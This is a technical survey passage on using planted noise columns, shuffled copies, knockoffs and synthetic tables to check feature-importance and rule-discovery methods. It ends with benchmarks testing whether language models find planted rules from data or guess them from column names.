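They also recommend growing a separate forest for prediction, because splits on reordered columns can reduce accuracy. They removed the correlations between columns in their simulations of detection rates, and warn that correlated columns can influence all the scores they compared. A newer score, from *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), penalises columns whose importance is unstable. This lowers the scores of noise columns with many values, but the paper does not claim to remove all the bias.

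### When shuffling creates impossible rows

Permutation importance has a different weakness when columns depend on each other. Shuffling the fare column in the Titanic data gives some third-class passengers a first-class fare. The training data contain hardly any such passengers, so the forest's predictions for them are largely arbitrary, and the resulting loss of accuracy can exaggerate the importance of the fare.

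The test in *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) uses a noise column to detect when a forest predicts a shuffled row from training rows unlike it. The tester adds a column of uniform random numbers before training. For every shuffled row, the program finds the training rows in the same leaf of each tree and calculates the average distance to them. Some distance is normal even when the shuffled column is independent of the others, so the program compares each column's distances with those for the noise column, which is certain to be independent. The test does not use the noise column's own importance.

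To get a p-value, the program pairs two distances for each row, one from shuffling the column being tested and one from shuffling the noise column. It randomly swaps the distances within pairs many times and counts how often the average difference is more extreme than the original one.

One simulation had eight signal columns, two of them correlated at 0.75. The test gave the correlated pair p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median p-values for the other six were well above 0.5. Another simulation had two groups of three correlated columns and two independent columns. The test correctly flagged the six correlated columns. Permutation importance ranked the independent columns last, while a slower score that shuffles values only among similar rows ranked them first.

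A well-calibrated test would give independent columns a median p-value of 0.5, so this test appears to be strict. This is probably because the forest often splits on signal columns, which keeps a shuffled row close to its leaf on those columns, but rarely splits on the noise column. The test may therefore miss weak dependence. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to about 0.7, although the importance scores were also only slightly inflated.

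The test fails when there are many columns, because the distances between rows become nearly the same whichever column is shuffled. In simulations with up to 250 columns and at most 150 rows, the p-values for correlated columns rose as the number of columns increased. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the columns into a few interpretable groups.

### Noise that improves accuracy

Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, show that a noise column can help to predict new rows, which all these corrections assume is impossible. They generated 100 rows with five signal columns and added up to 250 noise columns. They used bagging, a kind of random forest in which every column is a candidate at every split, and measured the error on 1,000 new rows.

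When the signal's variance was 1% of the error variance, adding noise columns kept improving accuracy. With about 25 of them, bagging beat the best random forest trained on the five signal columns alone. At 14%, adding noise columns improved accuracy until there were about 50, then reduced it. Noise columns that were correlated with a signal column but added no information of their own helped at higher signal strengths too.

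Mentch and Zhou explain this by comparing noise columns to a penalty that shrinks coefficients. When the signal is weak, a tree mostly fits random error. Noise columns replace signal columns in some of the splits, so each signal column influences fewer trees and has a smaller effect on the average prediction. Similarly, when linear regressions with uncorrelated columns are averaged, a column that appears in 60% of the models gets 60% of its ordinary coefficient. If added noise columns reduce its share of the models to 30%, its coefficient halves. This can be an improvement when the signal is weak, because the full coefficient would contain more error than information.

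This is a problem for tests that drop a group of columns, retrain the model and count the group as important if accuracy falls. Mentch and Zhou applied such a test, developed by Williamson and colleagues, to groups of noise columns at the 0.05 level, with 500 training rows and 1,000 test rows for each model. When the signal was weak and the group was large, the noise columns tested as significant almost 30% of the time.

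Whether these are false positives depends on the hypothesis. Mentch and Zhou argue that the tests are not necessarily wrong, since a significant result means only that the columns improve the model's performance, and these columns did. That defence is fair if the claim is about a particular training method with 500 rows. However, researchers usually run such a test to learn whether the columns contain information about the outcome. Random numbers cannot improve the best possible prediction from the signal columns, so for that claim the 30% is a real false positive rate, six times the stated level.

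Mentch and Zhou suggest testing whether columns are "essential" instead of important, meaning that they improve predictions more than random substitutes would. The tester replaces the columns with freshly drawn noise instead of dropping them, then retrains the model, so both models benefit equally from the extra columns. The rate of significant results stayed near 5% at every signal strength.

This works only if the substitutes have the right distribution. Mentch and Zhou tested noise columns that had a correlation of 0.7 with a signal column. When they replaced these columns with independent noise, the original columns very often came out as significant, except when the signal was very weak. Shuffling the original columns would cause the same problem, because it also breaks their correlation with the signal. A tester who planted the columns knows how to draw a matching substitute, but the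 distribution of a real column has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate can make the column look essential when it is not.

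## Noise columns as a cut-off for keeping variables

Noise columns can also serve as a cut-off for selecting real variables. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* (Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest version as a rule of thumb, which is to add one column of random numbers and discard as "junk" any feature less important than that column.

They trained random forests on listings of New York apartments. In a forest that predicted the rent, the random column had the lowest impurity importance, as it should. In a second forest, which predicted how much interest a listing would attract, the random column ranked above the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, so the rule would have discarded both. This happened because impurity importance has a known bias towards columns with many different values. Permutation importance ranked the random column last in both forests.

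Parr and colleagues also retrained each forest with one column removed at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. The random column scored below zero in both forests. It is therefore a poor cut-off for this measure, because a feature that contributes nothing would score zero and be kept.

### How often a useless feature passes

Suppose a useless feature behaves exactly like the noise column. Either one is equally likely to score higher, so the feature passes half the time. If the analyst adds m noise columns and requires a feature to score higher than all of them, the useless feature passes with probability 1/(m + 1), because it and the m noise columns are all equally likely to have the highest score.

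| Noise columns to beat | Chance that a useless feature passes | Expected to pass out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 19 | 5% | 5 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 0.05 |

The number of useless features that pass can be far from the average, because all 100 are compared with the same noise columns. With a single noise column, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. With 19, the average is 5, but 15 or more pass in about 6% of tables.

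A higher cut-off also rejects more signals. In the 200-row example from the first section, the signal's coefficient is 0.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. If the score is the size of the regression coefficient relative to its standard error, the signal outscores every noise column about half the time when there are 19 of them, but only about a fifth of the time when there are 199. The last row of the table, with 1,999 noise columns, matches a Bonferroni correction for 100 features, but adding that many columns would change the model whose variables the analyst wants to judge.

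### Shuffled copies and the Boruta algorithm

Redrawing the noise many times makes the bar less dependent on one lucky or unlucky draw. Boruta, an R package named after a Slavic forest god, does this with shuffled copies of the real columns. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, describe the procedure, and later papers add details of the test:

1. The program copies every column and shuffles each copy's values among the rows. It always makes at least five copies, even for a smaller table.
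2. It grows a random forest on the originals and copies together. Each column's score is its permutation importance divided by the standard deviation of that importance across the trees.
3. The best score among the copies becomes the bar, and every original that beats it gets a hit.
4. The program reshuffles the copies, grows a new forest and counts hits again.
5. A binomial test compares each column's number of hits with half the number of runs. The program confirms a column with significantly more hits, and rejects and removes one with significantly fewer.
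6. It stops when it has decided on every column or reached a limit on the number of runs. Any columns left over are "tentative".

*Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013) gives the test's default level as 0.01, and *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) applies a Bonferroni correction at each run. For twelve columns, the corrected level is 0.00083. A column that gets a hit in every run has a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5^n after n runs, so the program can confirm it after twelve runs.

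The original version also has three start-up rounds with lower bars, set in turn by the fifth, third and second best copy. The program can reject columns in these rounds but not confirm them.

Kursa and Rudnicki's first example is a table of ozone measurements with twelve columns. After 48 random forest runs, the program had confirmed nine columns and rejected three. One of the rejected columns had beaten the best copy in 12.5% of the runs, and two of the confirmed ones had failed to beat it in about 8%, so a single run could have misjudged any of these three. With a smaller maximum number of runs, two columns remained tentative.

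Shuffled copies are a fairer comparison than uniform random numbers, because each copy gives a tree as many possible splits as the original column. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes shuffling as "wiping out information but preserving distribution".

Boruta loses part of this advantage because it compares each column with the highest-scoring copy of any column. A two-category column may therefore have to beat the copy of a continuous one. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) warns that Boruta inherits the known problems of forest importance scores, including the effect of the number of categories. The problem should be worse with impurity importance. *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) notes that scikit-learn typically uses that score, whereas the original Boruta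 used the loss of accuracy. The corrected score by Nembrini and colleagues avoids the problem by subtracting only the importance of a column's own copy.

### Boruta on 480 noise columns

Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 competition. Its 2,000 rows lie around the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each corner was randomly assigned to one of two classes. Five columns hold the coordinates with some random error, 15 are random linear combinations of those five, and the other 480 are uniform noise. After running 51 random forests, Boruta had confirmed the 20 informative columns and rejected all 480 noise columns.

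They then split the rows ten times into training and test sets. A forest trained on all 500 columns was wrong on 29% of the test rows on average, and one trained on the columns that Boruta confirmed was wrong on 10%. A third forest used the same number of columns, taken from the top of a single forest's importance ranking, and was wrong on 11%. The ranking from one forest was therefore nearly as good as Boruta's selection, but the number of columns to keep came from Boruta.

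The binomial test accounts for the randomness of the shuffles and forests, but not for chance patterns in the data, because every run uses the same rows. If a useless column happens to correlate with the outcome in those rows, it does so in every run, and adding runs makes the program more likely to confirm it.

If the forests added no randomness of their own, Boruta would, with enough runs, confirm any column that scores above the median of the best copy's scores. In a table of independent noise columns, this would produce about 0.7 false positives on average, however many columns there are, and half of all such tables would have at least one. A Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level would allow an average of 0.05. Randomness in the forests makes Boruta stricter than this, because it raises the best score among many copies more than it raises a column's typical score. Removing the copies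 of rejected columns makes it less strict, because the best of fewer copies tends to score lower. Finding no false positives among Madelon's 480 noise columns is therefore a good result but not a surprising one.

In comparisons with similar methods, Boruta's cut-off does not seem to have made it miss many signals. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) compared it with five other forest-based procedures on simulated and real genetic data, and Boruta was the most powerful in the simulations. Kursa and Rudnicki (2026) released version 10.0.0 of the *Boruta* package in May 2026, and it still uses shuffled copies.

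### What shuffling loses

*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that shuffling a column breaks its correlation with the other columns as well as with the outcome. A useless column that is correlated with a signal column is also correlated with the outcome, but its shuffled copy is not. The column can therefore easily score higher than its copy without adding any information.

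Barber and Candès (2015) measured the effect in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, using generated tables of 300 rows and 100 columns in which every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.3. The outcome was a sum of the first 30 columns, all with the same coefficient, plus random error. By calculation, each of the 70 useless columns has a correlation of about 0.51 with the outcome, close to the 0.55 of a signal column.

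They entered the columns and their shuffled copies in a LASSO and chose a cut-off meant to keep the false discovery rate at 20%. Over 1,000 tables, the actual rate was 45.61%. When they replaced the shuffled copies with copies of their own design, called knockoffs, the rate was 12.29%.

Whether such columns are false positives depends on what the analyst wants to find. Barber and Candès count a column as useless if its coefficient is zero in a model that contains all the others. Kursa and Rudnicki designed Boruta to find every relevant column, including redundant ones, and accept that it may return highly correlated columns. In Madelon, for example, the 15 linear combinations count as correct answers although they derive from the first five columns.

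In *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, Mnich and Rudnicki (2018) defend the longer list with a genetic example. Small increases in the activity of three genes jointly suppress a fourth, whose activity is the outcome. The same three genes trigger a fifth, which changes by orders of magnitude but has no influence on the outcome. A good predictive model may need only the fifth gene, while a biologist looking for the mechanism needs the first three. A search for all relevant columns should return the first three genes and the fifth. If the measurements were exact, a method that looks for columns with information not found in the others should return only the first three. With noisy measurements, the fifth gene could still add information about the first three, so both methods could correctly report it.

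### How knockoffs keep the correlations

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a column that has the same correlations with the other columns as the original. The program constructs it without looking at the outcome. Suppose columns A and B have a correlation of 0.6. The two kinds of copy then compare as follows:

| Correlation between | Shuffled copy of A | Knockoff of A |
|---|---|---|
| the copy and B | about 0 | 0.6 |
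| the copy and A itself | about 0 | 0.2 |

The correlation between a column and its own knockoff should be as low as possible, so that the method can tell them apart. It cannot always be zero, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. In this example, the lowest possible value is 0.2 if the program treats both columns alike. If A and B had a correlation of 0.9, the lowest value would be 0.8, and a signal would be much harder to tell from its knockoff. Even an exact copy meets all the formal requirements for a knockoff, but *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) notes that it leads to no discoveries, because the original and the copy always score the same.

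The method then gives each variable a score W that compares it with its knockoff. Barber and Candès fit a LASSO to the originals and knockoffs together, gradually lowering the penalty from a level at which every coefficient is zero. As the penalty falls, columns enter the model, usually the strongest first. W is positive if the original enters before its knockoff and negative if the knockoff enters first, and its size is the penalty at which the first of the two enters. Other scores work too, such as the difference between the absolute coefficients or between two forest importances, provided that swapping a column with its knockoff flips the sign of W without changing its size.

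If a variable is useless, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score W is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is the same 50% chance as in the rule with one random column. The knockoff method leaves that chance unchanged for each variable and uses the negative scores to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to luck.

### The threshold

As a formula, the false discovery rate is the expected value of

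(useless variables kept) / (all variables kept),

where the fraction counts as zero if the method keeps nothing. To hold this rate at or below a target q, the method keeps every variable with a W of at least T, where T is the smallest t among the sizes of the scores that satisfies

(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Useless variables are equally likely to score above t or below −t, so the number of scores below −t estimates the number of useless variables above t. This estimate is usually too high because a signal occasionally scores negative too.

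Take ten variables with scores of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, −1, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and a target of 0.2:

| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The first value of t that meets the target is 3, so T = 3 and the method keeps six variables.

Barber and Candès also give a version without the added 1. Here it would stop at t = 0.8, where the fraction is 1/7, and keep seven variables. It controls only an approximation of the false discovery rate, which is close to the real one when the method keeps many variables. They found the added 1 necessary, in theory and in simulations, when the method keeps very few.

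The added 1 is a drawback in small tables, because the fraction can never be lower than 1 divided by the number of variables kept. At a target of 0.2, the method keeps at least five variables or none, and at 0.1 it keeps at least ten or none. In the example, an analyst who had chosen 0.1 would have kept nothing, not even the variable with a score of 9. A planted table with one signal column is a bad test of this method, because the method will nearly always miss the signal.

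The guarantee holds only for a target chosen in advance, so it no longer applies if an analyst sees such a result and then raises the target to 0.2. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) develops a version that lets analysts choose the target afterwards, and applies it to simulated and real clinical trials.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many tables, so with a target of 0.2, more than a fifth of the variables kept from a particular table may be useless.

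### Assumptions about the outcome or about the columns

The 2015 method assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the columns plus normally distributed error, and that the table has more rows than columns. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which work for any relation between the columns and the outcome and for any number of columns. But the analyst has to know the joint distribution of the columns, meaning how often each combination of values occurs.

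Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge. This shift makes sense when the researcher controls the columns, as in some genetic experiments, or has many rows with unknown outcomes. In a study of Crohn's disease, their method produced twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

Because the distribution is known, the analyst can also test a single column. The analyst redraws the column many times from its distribution given the other columns and recomputes its importance each time. If the original has higher importance than all m redrawn versions, its p-value is 1/(m + 1). This is the same formula as for m noise columns, but the redrawn versions have the right correlations with the other columns. The test is slow because the analyst has to repeat it for every column.

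Under model-X knockoffs, a column is useless if it adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. This definition gives odd results when one column is an exact combination of others. For example, two identical signal columns both count as useless, because each adds nothing once the other is known, so the method should keep neither. The overlapping fuzzy rules in Rass and Dallinger's tool have the same problem, so an analyst would have to remove the exact overlaps before using knockoffs on the rules.

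A common shortcut also breaks the guarantee. The shortcut is to train a model on the original columns alone, then replace one column with its knockoff and measure the loss of accuracy. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that a useless column and its knockoff are not interchangeable in this comparison. The model could fit accidental patterns in the original column during training, but the knockoff was not in the training data.

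### When the distribution is only an estimate

In most real tables, the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the columns. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove how much an error in the estimate can raise the false discovery rate. For each useless column, they compare the true distribution P of its values, given the other columns, with the estimate Q. The discrepancy is the sum over all rows of

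log [ P(original) Q(knockoff) / ( Q(original) P(knockoff) ) ],

where "original" and "knockoff" stand for the two values in that row. If the estimate is exact, this is zero. For any ε of zero or more, the false discovery rate is at most q·e^ε plus the probability that some useless column has a discrepancy above ε.

Suppose a column consists of independent coin flips with a 50% chance of heads, but that chance is estimated at 49%. In 100 rows, the column's discrepancy is typically about 0.3 in either direction, which raises the bound on the rate only moderately, from 0.2 to 0.2 × e^0.3, or 0.27. In 10,000 rows, the discrepancy is around 4 and the bound is useless. The same error matters more in a larger table because the extra rows make it easier to tell the original from the knockoff.

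This is a worst case over all possible scores, and Barber and colleagues stress that the actual rate may be much lower. An ordinary LASSO is not designed to detect a slight excess of heads. But they also cite examples in which the method did lose control of the false discovery rate. In these, the knockoffs matched the means and correlations of the columns, but the true distribution had heavy tails (frequent extreme values).

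Other results are more encouraging. *ARK* (2023) ran simulations with a target false discovery rate of 0.2, estimating the distribution from the same rows it used for the selection. The rate stayed under control across a range of sample sizes. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves that approximate knockoffs can still meet the target in very large tables. The main requirement is that about as many useless variables score above the threshold as below its negative. A review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), still lists two open problems: making knockoffs that detect more signals, and establishing when a wrong distribution does no harm.

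Planted tables can hide this weakness, because a program that is given the exact distribution will work better than it would on real data. A fair test requires the program to estimate the distribution from the table, and includes columns with heavy tails or other features that violate the program's assumptions.

### Recent comparisons

*Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) compares knockoffs with several other selection methods on simulated tables of 100 rows and 500 normally distributed columns, 5% of them signals. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, knockoffs had the lowest actual rate in all three designs. The program made knockoffs that match only means and correlations, which is enough to describe normal columns, so these tables suited the method. A method can also easily achieve a low rate by keeping very few variables. With about 25 signals and this target, the threshold with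 the added 1 would return nothing unless at least ten variables passed together.

*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compared 15 methods on 26 real datasets by how well the columns each method selected predicted the outcome. Oh's own method adds columns one at a time and credits each for the rows whose predictions it improves, ignoring the rows whose predictions it worsens. It did significantly better than 13 of the other 14 methods. The exception was VSURF, which starts by discarding every column whose importance is below a noise threshold. VSURF predicted about as well as Oh's method but needed 21 times as much computation.

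Zero does not work as a cut-off for Oh's score. Adding a noise column changes every prediction slightly, up or down, and the score counts only the improvements, so even a useless column scores above zero. This does little harm when ranking columns, because all their scores are raised by a similar amount, but it matters when the user has to decide how many to keep.

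## Searching for rules in data with planted structure

Boruta and knockoffs evaluate columns one at a time, whereas a program that searches for rules evaluates combinations of columns, and even a small table has an enormous number of combinations.

### How many rules a small table contains

Take a table with 20 yes-or-no columns and a yes-or-no outcome. A typical rule is "if column 3 is yes and column 8 is no, then the outcome is yes". A rule can require a yes from a column, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 − 1 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. Programs usually limit the number of conditions:

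| Conditions | Possible rules | Rows covered in a table of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 760 | 25 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 12.5 |

Now suppose that every value in the table, including the outcome, is a coin flip. A three-condition rule has a 0.16% chance of having no exceptions in 100 rows, but there are 9,120 such rules, so about 14 will have none. About ten of these cover at least six rows, and about two cover ten or more. A rule that is right ten times out of ten looks convincing because, considered on its own, it would have a p-value of 0.001, the chance that ten coin flips all come up heads.

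A Bonferroni correction for all 9,920 rules lowers the significance level to 0.000005, which a rule without exceptions reaches only if it covers at least 18 rows. This excludes nearly all the noise rules, but also most true rules. For example, if the outcome is yes in half of all rows and always yes under three particular conditions, the rule with those conditions covers 18 or more rows in only 7% of tables.

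The tester can find a less strict cut-off by running the same search on many noise tables and recording, for each one, the largest number of rows covered by a rule without exceptions. Fewer than 5% of noise tables contain such a rule that covers 15 or more rows. With 15 as the cut-off, the true rule passes in 26% of the tables where it is planted. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because few three-condition rules cover that many rows. On real data, the analyst can shuffle the outcome column instead of generating noise tables. Adding rows helps far more than improving the cut-off. In a table of 400 rows, the true rule covers about 50 and passes under either cut-off.

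### Itemsets in independent and copied columns

Some programs look for itemsets, which are sets of columns that are yes in the same rows, such as products that customers buy together. *Maximum Entropy Based Significance of Itemsets* (Tatti, 2019) tests whether smaller sets already explain an itemset. It predicts how often each combination of yes and no should occur, using only the frequencies of the smaller sets. Many predictions can fit those frequencies, so it takes the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. If the prediction uses only the frequencies of single columns, this amounts to assuming that the columns are independent.

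The score compares the observed share q of each combination with its predicted share p:

r = sum of q · log(q / p)

If the prediction is right, 2Nr approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where N is the number of rows, so a p-value can be calculated from it. For example, suppose two columns are each yes in half of 5,000 rows. If the columns are independent, the predicted number of rows where both are yes is 1,250. If the actual number is 1,300, 2Nr is about 8 and the p-value is about 0.005.

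Tatti generated two datasets, each with 100 columns and 5,000 rows. In one, all the columns were independent. In the other, each column was a copy of the one before, with a random share of the values flipped. The table shows the percentage of itemsets that the test flagged at the 0.05 level.

| Columns | Prediction uses | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | single columns | 5% | 4% | 3% |
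| independent | all smaller sets | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| copied | single columns | 14% | 24% | 3% |
| copied | single columns and pairs | 14% | 6% | 3% |

The error rate on the independent columns is about what it should be. But the program examined 156,699 itemsets in that table, so even an overall rate of 3% produces roughly 4,700 false positives. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0000003. When the prediction used all smaller sets, the overall rate rose to 6%. Tatti attributes the increase to overfitting, in which chance errors in the smaller sets' frequencies carry over into the prediction.

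A detection rate as low as 14% is expected for pairs in the copied table, because most of them are nearly independent. Each copying step weakens the correlation by a random factor, so after five or six steps the correlation is usually too small to detect. By calculation, a test of all 4,950 pairs should flag about 12% of them, and around two fifths of those would be chance findings.

The choice of prediction affects how many triples are flagged as significant. About 7% of pairs have a detectable correlation, so roughly a fifth of all triples contain such a pair. These triples look significant under a prediction that assumes independence, even though the third column adds nothing, like the noise column in a mixed rule from Rass and Dallinger's fuzzy-rule regression. When the prediction includes the pairs, the share of flagged triples falls from 24% to 6%.

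The same change had a large effect on real data. In a table of Belgian traffic accidents, the test flagged 97% of itemsets when the prediction assumed independence, 45% when it used pairs and 11% when it used all smaller sets. An analyst who tests only against independence will therefore find almost every itemset significant.

Tatti also let the program pick whichever smaller sets predicted each itemset best. It then flagged only about 1% of itemsets in both artificial tables. Selection here makes the p-values too large, whereas in Freedman's paradox it makes them too small, because the program picks the sets that leave the least unexplained.

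### Keeping the row and column totals

Rows can also differ in a way that makes unrelated columns look related. Suppose half of 10,000 customers buy any given item with 10% probability and the other half with 30% probability, and no purchase influences another. Each item sells to 20% of customers, so independence predicts that 400 people will buy both of two given items. On average, 500 do, because heavy buyers account for most joint purchases. A chi-squared test would flag nearly every pair of items, although the only real pattern is that some people buy more.

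Shuffling each column separately makes the comparison unfair because it spreads the purchases evenly over all customers. Swap randomization shuffles the table without changing how many items each customer bought (the row totals) or how many customers bought each item (the column totals). The program finds two customers and two items where, say, the first customer bought bread but not tea and the second bought tea but not bread. It then swaps the purchases, so that the first has tea and the second has bread.

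After many swaps, the analyst searches the new table for itemsets, then repeats the procedure to see which itemsets can arise from the totals alone. If the example has enough items to tell heavy buyers from light ones, the swapped tables will also have about 500 customers who bought both items in each pair, so an original count of 500 will not be unusual.

The method makes less sense when a row total has no natural meaning. In a weather table with one column for rising pressure and another for falling pressure, a swap can create a row that marks the pressure as both rising and falling on the same night.

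### The Long Island sea breeze

Adaricheva, Bernhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Importance of overnight parameters to predict Sea Breeze on Long Island*, searched a weather table of this kind. It had 120 rows, one for each day of June from 2017 to 2020, and 70 yes-or-no columns about the preceding day and night, such as whether the pressure was high between 11 pm and 1 am. A sea breeze occurred on 54 of the days. Their program looked for combinations of columns that were always followed by a sea breeze, although it could leave out a few unusually humid days.

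To check that the rules reflected real weather, they kept the outcome columns and filled all the others with random values, with 40% set to yes as in the original table. They then compared the number of rules at three minimum support levels, counted here in days instead of as a share of the rows.

| Minimum support | Rules in the random table | Rules in the real table |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 203 | 1,035 |
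| 8 days | 5 | 266 |
| 11 days | 1 | 33 |

At a support of six days, the random table produced a fifth as many rules as the real one, so a single rule with that support is weak evidence. At eight days, the random table produced less than a fiftieth as many.

Adaricheva and colleagues gave each column a relevance score instead of relying on single rules. The score is high if the column appears often in rules that predict a sea breeze and rarely in rules that predict its absence. In earlier experiments on several thousand small random tables, the average score was between 1 and 2. In the real weather table, high pressure between 11 pm and 1 am scored 248 at a support of six days. Most columns in the random table had insignificant scores, but a few stood out. At a support of eight days, only nine of its columns scored above zero, and at eleven there were too few rules to calculate the scores.

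This is good evidence that the real table contains some structure, but the rule counts exaggerate how much. Many of the real columns are correlated. For example, high pressure at midnight usually means high pressure at 2 am. One pattern or coincidence can therefore produce dozens of similar rules. The random columns were independent, so a coincidence in that table did not produce many similar rules. Shuffling the sea breeze column and leaving the weather columns intact would have been a better comparison, because it preserves the correlations between them. The results also seem to come from a single random table, so they do not show how much the number of rules varies by chance.

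The resulting forecast, using all the columns, was right on 78 of 112 days, or 70%. Always predicting no sea breeze would have been right on 58. The program had found its rules on the same days, so the 70% is probably too optimistic. The comparison with the random table covers only rule counts and relevance. Running the forecast on that table too would have shown how much of the accuracy came from overfitting.

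### Five planted rules and two irrelevant columns

Nobody knows the true rules for the sea breeze, so that comparison could not show which rules the program missed. In *A Novel Tropical Geometry-based Interpretable Machine Learning Method*, Yao, Derksen and colleagues (2021) planted five rules over six columns and added two noise columns, x7 and x8. An observation was positive if it met at least one rule.

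The method is a neural network that learns fuzzy rules, including where "low" ends and "high" begins. It uses functions from tropical geometry, a version of algebraic geometry built from straight-line pieces. These functions start out smooth, which makes training easier, and become more angular as training proceeds. The table shows what one network learned from a dataset of 400 rows.

| Planted rule | Share of rows | Result |
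|---|---|---|
| A: x2 < 3.8, x3 > −2, x6 = 1 | 8.25% | merged with B |
| B: x2 > 6.3, x3 > −2, x6 = 1 | 7.5% | merged with A |
| C: x1 < 1, x4 > 2, x6 = 0 | 9% | found |
| D: x3 > 0, x5 > −1, x6 = 0 | 2% | found, with two wrong conditions added |
| E: x1 < 1, x5 > −1.5, x6 = 0 | 10.75% | found |

Merging A and B is not an error, since the combined rule is that x2 is either low or high. Yao and colleagues attribute the trouble with D to its rarity, since it applies to only eight rows. Its overlap with rule E makes it even harder to learn. Any row that meets D also meets E if x1 is below 1, which happens about 70% of the time, so D alone explains only two or three rows in the table. A tester who plants several rules should therefore count the rows that each one explains alone.

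Neither noise column appeared in the learned rules, so the method passed this test. The test was easy, though, because there were only two noise columns and conditions with small contributions were removed before the rules were displayed.

With 50 rows instead of 400, average accuracy fell from 96% to 64%. Always answering "negative" would have been right 58% of the time. Yao and colleagues then gave the network one rule to start from. In one case that rule wrongly required x7 to be high, and the trained network dropped the condition. Accuracy was 75% with this flawed rule and between 67% and 73% with the correct ones. But each test set had only ten rows, and accuracy typically varied by 10 to 20 points between splits, so these results don't show that the flawed rule helped more.

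### Language models on planted rules

Large language models can read examples and propose rules in ordinary words. An early test of this, *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), planted rules such as "students with an A in math will be admitted". It used decision trees and logistic regressions to set the outcomes, and presented many of the examples as text, so a model first had to work out which features the text described. It made the task harder by adding irrelevant features, flipping some outcomes or combining more conditions in a rule.

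The main score, the hypothesis discovery rate, is the share of true features the model finds, multiplied by the average accuracy (from 0 to 1) of its descriptions of their effects. A model that finds four of five features and describes them with an average accuracy of 0.75 scores 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. False rules do not lower this score.

The four models that Liu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best score was 93.8% on the simplest tasks and 38.8% on rules four conditions deep. Adding irrelevant features also lowered the score of the model that had led on the simplest tasks, to 38.3%. The experiments also revealed a problem that does not depend on how strong the model is.

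### What a column's name gives away

Unlike a regression, a language model can use the names of the columns as well as their values. If a noise column is called RANDOM, like the one in Rass and Dallinger's salary data, the model can classify it as noise from the name alone. If the same column is called "hours of study" and the outcome is an exam grade, the model may report an effect because one is plausible.

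Liu and colleagues tested how well models could guess the planted rules by asking for rules without showing them any data. On the simplest college admission and shoe sales tasks, the models scored above 50%. On the tasks about voting and personality, where the planted rules were harder to guess, they scored below 20%. A score of 60% on college admission could therefore mean that a model learned almost nothing from the examples.

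They also reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in math got in. Three of the four models still found the reversed rules when they were simple. With more features or deeper rules, the models' average score fell below 15%.

A good test should therefore vary the names and the data separately:

| | Plausible name | Implausible name |
|---|---|---|
| Signal column | the model can guess the effect | a model that trusts names misses it |
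| Noise column | a model that trusts names reports it | the model can dismiss it without looking |

Planted columns show whether the model uses the data only when their names are misleading, with an implausible name on the signal and a plausible one on the noise. A simpler check is to run the model repeatedly on the same table, both with the original names and with neutral codes such as c1 and c2. If the results differ consistently between the two versions, the names must be responsible, because the data are identical.

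Using names can be reasonable, because background knowledge helps when data are scarce. On real tasks, Liu and colleagues got the best predictions by giving models research literature along with the examples. But if a planted rule matches common sense, the test cannot show whether a model found the rule in the data or guessed it from background knowledge. This is a particular risk when a language model designs the test, because another model may find its hypotheses easy to guess. For the synthetic part of *DiscoveryBench* (2024), for example, a model generated the subject areas, hypotheses and distractor columns.

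### Planted mechanisms in 2026

The OpenHypBench benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) is much larger and stricter. It has 15 tables, each with 1 to 10 million rows and 53 to 65 columns, and 351 planted mechanisms in total. The columns have realistic names from public datasets on subjects such as health and finance. Some are null columns, which are independent noise. Others are decoys, which correlate with a cause of the outcome but have no effect themselves.

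The method being tested is given only the table and the name of the outcome, not the number of mechanisms. It has to state each effect precisely, for example that the probability of losing a customer rises by six percentage points once the last purchase was more than 47 days ago. The evaluator then changes that variable in the hidden model that generated the data and measures the change in the outcome. A claim counts as correct only if its form, direction and conditions are right and the size of the effect is within 10% of the true value. A claim of six points therefore requires a true effect between about 5.5 and 6.7 points.

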